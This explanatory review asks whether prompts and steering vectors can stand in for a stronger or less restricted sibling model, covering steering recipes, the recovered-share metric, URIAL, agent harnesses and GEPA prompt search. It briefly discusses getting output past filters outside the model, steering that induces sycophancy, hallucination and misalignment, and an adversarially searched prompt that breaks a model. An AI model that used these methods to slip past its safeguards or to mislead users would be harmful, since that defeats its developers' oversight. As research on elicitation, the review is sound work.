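# Can system prompts and activation steering recover the behaviour of a more capable or less restricted model?

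## What separates two models of one family, and how is a substitute judged?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. The first stage, pretraining on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. It consists of imitation of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a checker accepts.

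Developers usually release models in families. Models in a family share an origin or a developer but differ in size, training or the restrictions on their use, and one will often solve problems or answer requests that another will not. Fine-tuning one model to behave like another means training its weights further, which takes data and computing time. Two other methods need less of both and work without changing the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally at each layer for each token. How much of another model's behaviour either method can reproduce depends on where the difference came from and on what counts as reproducing it.

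### Where siblings differ

The deepest differences come from size and pretraining data, which determine what the network knows and how much it can work out in one pass. The effect of post-training is hard to isolate. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family in which this is possible, because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. They trained two versions from their base model: Think, which reasons step by step before it answers, and Instruct, which gives shorter and more direct replies. They also applied reinforcement learning to a small base model without any other post-training first.

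Models in most families are harder to compare. Qwen3, a widely used open family, has no released base model at 32 billion weights, so outside researchers cannot compare that model with its own starting point. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the developers trained the flagship models to answer both with and without a written chain of reasoning, then trained the smaller ones to imitate the flagships. An 8-billion and a 32-billion Qwen3 therefore differ in both size and training route, and if a substitute closes part of the gap between them, we cannot tell which difference it made up for.

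Sometimes the two "models" are a single set of weights under different settings, the most important of which is the amount of reasoning. *Exstill* (2026) collects figures from developers' own reports: the 4-billion Qwen3 scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rises from 67.1% to 76.3% across eight benchmarks when its effort setting goes from 25 to 100, while producing about two and a half times as much output. The software turns off Qwen3's reasoning with text, by putting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. The model was post-trained on such blocks, so it answers immediately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) likewise treats thinking as a flag on the request. Commercial providers sell similar switches, but *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which toggled reasoning in five frontier families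 while holding each model fixed, cautions that a token cap at one company and an effort tier at another do not trigger comparable amounts of computation.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory, runs checks, and calls the model repeatedly in a loop. The system prompt is another setting, and it can be the only difference between two products. Some restrictions are also outside the model, such as a separate classifier that screens requests and may block one or send it to a weaker model (called classifier fallback). Two releases can therefore share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do.

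These differences are not equally open to a prompt or a vector.

| Where the difference lies | What a prompt can do | What a steering vector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Size and pretraining data | Supply missing facts as text, but no extra computing capacity | Strengthen or weaken what the network already computes |
| Post-training | Describe or demonstrate the wanted behaviour | Push activations towards those typical of the behaviour |
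| System prompt | Replace it, if the user controls it | Imitate part of its effect |
| Amount of reasoning | Ask for more, within the token limit | Make habits such as backtracking more frequent |
| Harness | Explain tools that exist, but not provide them | Nothing directly |
| Filters outside the model | Change what the filter reads, not the filter | Change the output that a filter reads, not the filter |

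*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's computation to a path across a landscape, a comparison that explains the pattern. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Prompts and steering therefore work within a landscape that training has already fixed.

Prompting and steering are also less separate than the table suggests, because a prompt works by changing activations too. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured that change by running the same reply through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations of some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas a fixed vector typically shifts every token's activations equally.

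Prompting and steering also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, but steering requires access to the model's internals while it runs. That means holding the weights or working for the company that does. Users of a closed model only exchange text with it, so they cannot steer it.

### How to build a steering vector

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) derives a vector for backtracking, the habit of abandoning one approach to a problem and trying another. The paper does this for small models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger model R1.

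The work begins with contrasting texts, ideally matched pairs that differ only in one behaviour, such as backtracking. Where no such pairs exist, a common shortcut is to contrast the texts that show the behaviour with the whole collection. Venhoff and colleagues took this shortcut. They generated reasoning chains for 500 tasks and had another model, GPT-4o, label the passages where backtracking or another behaviour occurred.

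Next comes averaging. One runs the texts through the model, picks a layer, and records the activations there. For each token these form a long list of numbers (about two thousand in a model of two billion weights, and more in larger ones). Averaging the lists over the relevant tokens and texts gives one mean list for each set. Subtraction then gives the vector:

v = (mean activation on texts with the behaviour) − (mean activation on the contrasting texts)

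If the two means were (2, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 3), the vector would be (1, 0, −2). Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, as in the middle position, and leaves the direction in which they differ. That direction also reflects unintended differences, such as length or topic, so the choice of texts matters a lot.

The raw vector must be rescaled to a sensible size. Venhoff and colleagues rescaled theirs to the length of the average activation at that layer. Others rescale the vector to length one and multiply it by a strength α. During generation, steering replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the rescaled vector. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

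Choosing the layer is partly trial and error. Venhoff and colleagues computed a candidate vector at every layer, estimated how much adding each one would shift the model's next-token predictions, and chose the one with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers that mostly track particular words. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows good practice in the other steps. It computes its vector from half of a set of 100 items and tests it on the other half. It adds the vector at layer 40, at every token, and includes a run with α set to zero to isolate any difference caused by the software alone.

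The strength of steering is hard to set because too little has no effect and too much damages the text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual remedy is to try a range of strengths and sample hundreds of steered answers for each vector. Even then, steering is "not uniformly reliable" (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026).

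The recipe has an especially direct variant for siblings, which runs the same prompts through both models, subtracts the weaker or untrained sibling's activations from the other's, and averages the differences. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors this way from a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, then injects them during the prompt and the first tokens of the reply. Each vector is the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations at one layer. The method requires that someone has already trained the second sibling and can read its activations.

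All of these vectors are extracted, meaning that they are computed by subtraction, without optimisation. A trained vector starts as an arbitrary list of numbers, and an optimiser adjusts it until the steered model assigns high probability to the desired responses, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Bao and colleagues report that trained vectors are generally more effective. They also train the strength together with the direction, which removes the search over α. The distinction affects what counts as "without training", because a trained vector learns from example answers, even though it has only a few thousand numbers compared with the model's billions of weights. If those answers come from the stronger sibling, the vector's success is weaker evidence that the steered model already had the ability.

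### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability it already has. A test measures what a model does under one set of conditions. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and the best result the model can be brought to produce.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation made much more difference on some agentic tasks than moving from one model version to another. The paper also calculates that if each of nine settings (prompt, tools, reasoning and so on) delivered 95% of what it could, and the losses were independent, only 63% of the full performance would remain. This figure is an illustration, because real settings interact. The paper's audit of published evaluations found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed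 whether reasoning was switched on, so readers of most of these articles can't tell how much of a reported weakness comes from the model rather than its settings.

The difference between two models of one family may be partly an elicitation gap, meaning that the weaker model has an ability ordinary tests miss, and partly a real lack of ability. If a good prompt lifts the weaker model to the stronger one's level, the weaker model already had the ability. A failed substitute doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do, because another prompt, a steering vector or a little fine-tuning might succeed. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique alongside prompt optimisation, tools and teams of agents.

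### The recovered share

To compare substitutes one needs a number. Let B be the weaker model's score on some test, T the stronger model's, and S the score of the substitute, meaning the weaker model with a prompt or vector added. The recovered share is

(S − B) / (T − B)

It is 0 if the substitute does no better than the weaker model and 1 if it matches the stronger one.

The formula comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), where it is called "performance gap recovered" and measures how close a strong model fine-tuned on a weak model's labels, which contain mistakes, comes to the same strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. With a GPT-4 base model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the share of the gap recovered on language tasks was typically about half, and nearly 80% with an improved training method. The model being trained in that work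 already had the strong weights. A prompted or steered substitute has only the weaker sibling's weights, so the same percentage would be more surprising.

On a test of 100 questions, the weaker model might score 40, the stronger one 70 and the substitute 61. The share of the gap recovered is then (61 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 21/30, or 70%. To compare which questions each model gets right, we can assume for simplicity that the stronger model and the substitute both correctly answer all 40 questions that the weaker model does.

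| Questions | Number | Weaker model | Stronger model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both siblings solve | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the stronger sibling solves | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Neither sibling solves | 30 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 70 | 61 |

The substitute solves 15 of the 30 additional questions that the stronger model solves, so it has recovered half of the gains. It also solves 6 questions that the stronger model can't. These successes are welcome, but counting them as recovered gains would wrongly raise the share from 50% to 70%.

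The share also becomes erratic when B and T are close, because the gap between them is the denominator. One extra success moves the share by about 3 percentage points when the gap is 30 questions, and by 50 when the gap is 2. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scores 11.4% and the ceiling is 19.6%, so one point of accuracy is worth about 12 points of share. The best method scores 21.8%, only 2.2 points above the ceiling, but its share is 126.83%. If the supposedly weaker model scores higher, the share is meaningless, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on plain accuracy in its main text because variations in the share across weak models gave no meaningful insight.

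Even when the gap is wide, the recovered share depends on the choice of T. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly several methods could make a model show unwanted traits, with another model grading the answers out of 100. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a Qwen 2.5 model scored 4.35 unmodified and 90.46 with steering. Two methods that rely on fine-tuning reached 60.13 and 91.02, so the steered model's recovered share is about 154% against the first and 99% against the second. Across both models and all three traits in that comparison, the share against the first method ranges from about 12% to 154%, so no single percentage could describe the effect of steering.

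So the share is worth reporting only with B, S and T beside it, and preferably with the answers to individual questions.

### Three meanings of "recover"

Claims that a substitute has "recovered" a sibling's behaviour tend to conflate writing in the same style, getting the same score, and behaving the same way on new inputs.

Style is the easiest difference to see and the weakest evidence that one model can substitute for another. Venhoff and colleagues found that thinking models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and backtracked and voiced uncertainty more often. Adding the right steering vector increased the proportion of tokens devoted to these habits. This shows that steering can control the habits, but not that it leads to more correct answers, because a model can abandon an approach that is good or do so at the wrong moment.

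An equal score is a stronger claim, but it can hide many differences between two models. The best evidence comes from the related field of model compression, which aims to save memory. Developers there routinely argue that a compressed model is as good as the original because its accuracy barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and Krishnan, 2024) found that some answers nevertheless change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and that the compressed models were noticeably worse at writing free-form answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons from public records. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. A prompted or steered model may well differ more from its sibling than a compressed model does from its original, though that is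 an inference from one field to another.

Singh also shows how to calculate the number of questions needed to claim that two models are equal. The number depends on how often only one of the two models answers a question correctly. In the worked example, this happens on 21 of 100 questions (15 solved only by the stronger model and 6 only by the substitute). At that rate, even if the two models' true accuracies were identical, showing that they score within 2 points of each other would take roughly 3,250 questions, which is far more than many tests have.

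Scores can also change when ability does not. In a small check on the same outputs from one model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A prompt that only gets a base model to put its answer where the grader looks could produce a large recovered share in the same way.

Comparing the models question by question removes part of the problem. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) study attempts to undo the effects of leaked test questions on a model, but their argument also applies to substitute models. If a method leaves half the questions too easy for the model and makes the other half too hard by the same amount, the average score matches the reference model's even though the model's chance of success is wrong on every question. They therefore sample many answers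 to each question, estimate the probability that the model solves it, and average the absolute differences from the reference model, so that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. A substitute that fails every question would still look close to a reference model that fails most of them, so they also group questions by difficulty and give each group equal weight.

The claim about new inputs needs the most evidence. Testing it means fixing the prompt or vector first, then trying the model on material that played no part in choosing it, including different kinds of task. Unseen questions from the same benchmark are not enough, because a prompt fitted to the benchmark's format will pass them. The experiment by Perin and colleagues shows how a substitute can match the target trait but fail elsewhere. When they steered the Qwen model towards hallucination, meaning invented facts, it scored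 88.96 on that trait, compared with 73.98 for the model edited with the first fine-tuning method, a recovered share of about 124%. On school mathematics, which nobody had tried to change, the steered model fell from 78.54 to 71.57, while the fine-tuned model scored 79.53. A test of hallucination alone would have missed this loss and suggested that steering had more than reproduced the effect of fine-tuning.

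## Can a prompt stand in for post-training?

Post-training is expensive, and the influential superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a good prompt could replace much of it. The hypothesis holds that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge it will use, and that later training mainly teaches it to present that knowledge in the style of a helpful assistant. The name comes from the 2023 paper LIMA, which fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples and found that its answers often won comparisons with ChatGPT's.

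### Teaching style by example

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in individual tokens. They had the post-trained model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, then checked what the base model would have predicted at each position, given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely prediction at 77.7% of positions and ranked among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However" and "sorry" or the openings of lists, and they became rarer as an answer went on.

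These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because at each position the base model was continuing the chat model's words. A single different token near the start can determine whether a reply refuses, answers or goes off topic. Given only a question, base models often repeat it or make up further questions.

Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a prompt could supply the right start. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three fixed questions with answers. Each answer acknowledges the question, goes through numbered points and closes with a friendly summary. One is a lengthy, sympathetic refusal to help torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity and three other qualities, and ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average scores on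 a scale of 1 to 5 and the recovered share calculated from them.

| Base model | Simple template | With URIAL | Post-trained sibling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 91% |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 105% |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 | – |

Given examples with unstyled answers and no general instructions, the smaller Llama scored only 3.18, so most of the gain came from the styling and the instructions. But style counts for a lot on this test, since clarity and engagement are two of the six qualities in the average. The open models remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues wrote that those tasks, and work as an interactive agent, may still need training.

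Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave the same prompt to nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which few people outside OpenAI have been able to use. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The post-trained version of each model had a higher average score than the prompted base model.

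| Model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: post-trained | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only for the first two models in the table, both of which appeared in the original paper. Lin and colleagues had suggested that post-training matters less when the base model is strong. The results for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 suggest the opposite, but developers' post-training had also improved in the meantime, so the strength of the base model may not be the cause.

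Some of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. The original experiments always took the most probable next token and penalised repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that these settings alone raised an unprompted Mistral-7B-v0.2 to 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. When the unprompted model gets the same settings, URIAL recovers about 30% of the first-turn gap for that model and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. These shares don't refute the 91% above, because Lin and colleagues used different tests and models, but they show how much the figure depends on whether the unprompted model has the same decoding settings as the prompted one.

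Better examples helped up to a point. URIAL demonstrates only single exchanges, and adding follow-up questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the post-trained version. Adding more single exchanges stopped improving the first-turn score after 10 to 30, though more than 200 would have fit in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also searched for the three additional examples that raised the score most. These took Llama-3.1-8B to 7.81 on the first turn, closing 77% of the gap, but this figure is optimistic because the search used MT-Bench itself to choose the examples.

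One of their experiments tested what a base model takes from such examples. When the prompt included the three answers without their questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83, almost as high as with the complete examples (6.95). Pairing each question with an answer to a different question of the same kind gave 6.26, the same as using no examples. Answers from an unrelated category, which were wrong in both style and content, lowered the score to 3.73. This fits the view that the examples mainly show the model how a reply should look.

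The most informative comparison gave prompting and fine-tuning the same data, from a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. On the first turn of a conversation, the two methods performed almost equally well for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though none of the training examples had a second turn. Adding examples to the prompt made second-turn answers worse, and eventually worse than with no prompt. The prompted models had learned a way of answering single questions that worked badly in a conversation.

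### Post-training against better agent software

Chat is the setting that most favours the view that post-training is about style. METR (2024) instead tested agents, models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. It measured the effects of post-training and agent software on the same scale. The 195 tasks included repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service and answering research questions using a browser.

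METR first compared versions of GPT-4 in the same harness, a simple loop that let the model run commands and Python code. The base version, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points, a 95% confidence interval). The June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training, completed 30% (±6). METR then kept that release and improved the harness, adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. This agent completed 38% (±6).

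METR calculated that post-training added 26 percentage points and the better software added 8, though the gain from software was not statistically significant. Post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best harness.

The 5% may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely. For some kinds of task, METR also checked beforehand that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could sometimes succeed, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The final version of the harness contains a fine-tuned model, so even the 8 points depended partly on training.

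Later estimates of how much a harness helps vary widely. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five commercial models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that usually require tools. Changing only the harness shifted accuracy by up to 28 points for one model, Claude Opus 4.7. METR (2026), however, measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and found that two specialised products, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than its own default harnesses. The effect can look larger when it is expressed as an equivalent increase in pretraining computation. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that one agent harness helped as much as using about ten times the pretraining computation.

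These findings are compatible if a poor harness can greatly reduce a model's performance while an elaborate harness improves little on a competent one. METR had seen signs of this in 2024, when two public agent programs, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than its simple loop with the same model. But both Starace and METR's 2026 test used only post-trained models, so they don't show that a harness can replace post-training. The one direct comparison, on GPT-4, suggests it mostly can't.

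### Automatic prompt search

A systematic search might find prompts that a person would miss in a day or two of writing them by hand. The best-known current method is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), which changes only a system's prompts.

GEPA starts with a pool of one simple prompt. In each round it takes a prompt from the pool and runs the system on three training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores, and any comments from the grader, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search failed to find. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. The system then repeats the three tasks with the revision. If the score improves, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

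To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on each validation task, drops those that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on many tasks. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck on one idea. Over four benchmarks, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt.

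The resulting prompts contain detailed advice. For one step of a question-answering system, the starting prompt only named the inputs and asked for a search query. The final version explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question and that the next query should look for the missing one. In its example, the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the next query should look for the region.

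Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 trial runs for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | Trial runs for GEPA |
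|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Delegating requests without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mixed mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
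| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, and about 6 points higher on average. The claim that it needs up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678 runs.

GEPA's two largest wins, on HotpotQA and HoVer, came in systems that search Wikipedia in several steps. Its feedback on these tasks listed the documents still missing, while GRPO learned only from a score. GEPA therefore got more information from each run, which is an advantage of the method but doesn't show that prompts are more powerful than weights. GRPO training also helped surprisingly little, gaining one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs and losing slightly on IFBench. It used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Agrawal and colleagues tried training all the weights on only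 one task, a shortened HoVer, and saw a similar gap.

AIME is the exception. Of the benchmarks, it requires the longest reasoning, and its task needs the least explanation. Qwen3 8B attempted each of the 30 problems five times. It answered correctly in 41 of the 150 attempts at first, 48 with GEPA's prompt, and 57 after reinforcement learning with GRPO, so the prompt recovered 44% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

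Qwen3 8B's developer had already post-trained it, so the experiment compared GEPA with one extra round of training for a particular task. It did not test whether a prompt could turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

#### Replications and failures

Tests by other groups in 2026 had more modest results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to about 90.8% with only 445 scored runs. A handwritten prompt gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Part of GEPA's gain came from formatting. Its prompt specified exact values instead of decimals and a fixed way to write multiple-choice answers, so some answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. The result held on new questions, but it comes from a single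 search, and a second search might have given a different result.

A prompt can also spoil the format of an answer. In the original GEPA paper, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The prompt they found surrounded the usual instructions with trivia about honey and the Nile, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

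A prompt optimised for one model may also work badly on another. Agrawal and colleagues reported good transfer, with prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raising GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, GEPA's prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, where they raised algebra scores from 91.67% to 100% and graduate-level science scores from 88.89% to 94.44%. Hand-written prompts did better than GEPA's for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests and for GLM 5 on algebra. The scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had only 36 questions. If so, DeepSeek's gains amount to three more correct answers in algebra and two more in science.

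Optimising a prompt helps less when people have already worked on it. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve the instructions of a reviewer, a model that checks another model's tool calls. The new instructions scored 1.5 and 2.8 points higher than careful manual ones on two accuracy measures, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599.

The search can also fail outright. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions about as often as human respondents do. GEPA had 1,000 training prompts, another 1,000 for validation and about 8,000 scored runs, but it never found an instruction better than the original. Agrawal and colleagues had reported large gains for the same model. A likely reason for the failure is that the score only recorded whether the model's verdict matched one person's on one question,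 which gives little basis for writing a new rule, unlike feedback that identifies a missing document. The sycophancy paper's main method trains the model instead.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

So far, training has generalised better than prompting in at least one setting, the second turn of a conversation, but prompting often generalises better for new factual information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put material in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same material, then tested it on conclusions that followed from the material but did not appear in it.

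Lampinen and colleagues started from the "reversal curse". A model fine-tuned on the statement that B's mother is A typically cannot say who A's son is, though it can easily do so when the statement is in its prompt. They repeated the test with an existing set of descriptions of invented celebrities. With the whole set in the prompt, the model identified people from their descriptions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on text that put the name first, it almost always chose one of the incorrect names offered, which it had been trained to produce.

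The other tests used made-up words to rule out knowledge from pretraining. One tested whether the model could reverse a hundred comparisons, such as femp being more dangerous than glon. Another used 69 syllogisms, such as this one: if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The prompt beat fine-tuning on both, though its lead on the reversals was smaller than with the celebrities. In a larger test, the facts formed a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with every noun, verb and adjective replaced. The prompt's overall lead in that test was moderate.

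There were exceptions:

- When the material contained only one fact about a category, namely what larger category it belonged to, the prompt hardly helped the model to infer the rest.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some of the tests, including the syllogisms.
- On an invented procedure for transforming formulas, the prompt was better with few examples, but adding examples improved only the fine-tuned model.
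- Fine-tuning managed some reversals when the facts belonged to the larger hierarchy, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer.

Training could also provide the prompt's advantage. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the material in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched the prompt on the celebrities and in many cases surpassed it elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning had left out these conclusions, which the model could draw when the facts were in its prompt.

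The main results come from one model and mostly from nonsense vocabulary, which itself makes long prompts harder to use. Replacing the celebrities' names with invented words considerably reduced the prompt's success. Still, the results suggest that a prompt is often the better tool when one sibling model differs from another because it has learned some additional facts, and those facts fit in the prompt. Supplying them as text may allow more flexible reasoning than a simple round of fine-tuning would. Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of behaviour, a habit of responding well as a conversation develops, which is hard to state as a fact from which the model can draw conclusions.

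### Expert personas

Many system prompts assign a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician", without supplying any facts. If post-training has left expert knowledge unused, such a persona might bring it out. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this and found that personas improve the manner of an answer but often make its content less accurate.

Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Where Persona Prompting Works And When It Backfires* describes experiments in which expert personas raised scores in five of eight task categories. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science and technology questions and 0.40 for reasoning, and they also rose for writing and role-play. The gains came from tone, structure and adherence to a requested format. Personas also made models better at declining harmful requests. Scores fell in mathematics,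 coding and the humanities, where an answer depends more on exact recall or strict logic.

The harm is easier to see on a test that doesn't grade presentation, such as MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. More detail in the persona strengthened the tone and safety behaviour but reduced accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a model acquires factual recall in pretraining and can use it without further instructions, so extra text about how to behave only interferes. The falling scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, since a long prompt might distract a model for other reasons.

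The effect of a persona also depends on the model. R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 6.78 over the eight categories without a persona and 6.73 with one, as gains in some categories nearly offset losses in others. Models with more training in following instructions showed the largest improvements in tone and safety and the largest losses of factual accuracy.

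## Can steering make a base model reason like its trained sibling?

GEPA's prompts fell short of reinforcement learning on only one benchmark, competition mathematics, which also demands the longest reasoning. A steering vector might come closer to the effect of training because it acts on the model's computation throughout the answer, while a prompt can only describe how to reason before the answer begins.

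Whether steering can do this depends on what training for reasoning changes. A base model may already be able to check a result or split a problem into parts, but rarely do so when it would help. In that case, applying steering vectors at the right moments could replace much of the training. If training instead builds these skills from scratch, the base model has no existing skill for a vector to strengthen.

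### A base model steered by a thinking model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested the first possibility by combining two models. A base model generates the answer, while a thinking model processes the text as it is generated and determines when and how to steer the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted reasoning into types without choosing the types in advance. Thinking models answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and produced 430,122 sentences of reasoning. The researchers averaged the thinking model's activations over the tokens in each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a fixed dictionary. Such dictionaries usually have more entries than the activations have numbers, but these had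 only 5 to 50. At most three entries could be active for one sentence, so each entry behaved like a category. OpenAI's o4-mini read sample sentences and gave the categories names such as "Stating Known Equations" and "Planning Next Steps". Between 10 and 20 categories described the reasoning fairly well.

Next, the hybrid needs a vector for each category. Venhoff and colleagues collected sentences that belonged strongly to a category, along with the text before each one. They trained each vector to make the base model, given that earlier text, more likely to write the thinking model's sentence and less likely to write its own. The vectors act a little over a third of the way through the model's layers. One further vector, trained on random passages of the thinking model's text, captures features those passages share, such as first-person writing.

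While the hybrid answers a question, the thinking model processes the same text, and the autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to pick the category that should come next. The software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. It tries several strengths over shorter and longer stretches of recent text, then keeps the resulting token to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability. The hybrid steered an average of 6.5% to 21.5% of tokens per problem, depending on the models and the test.

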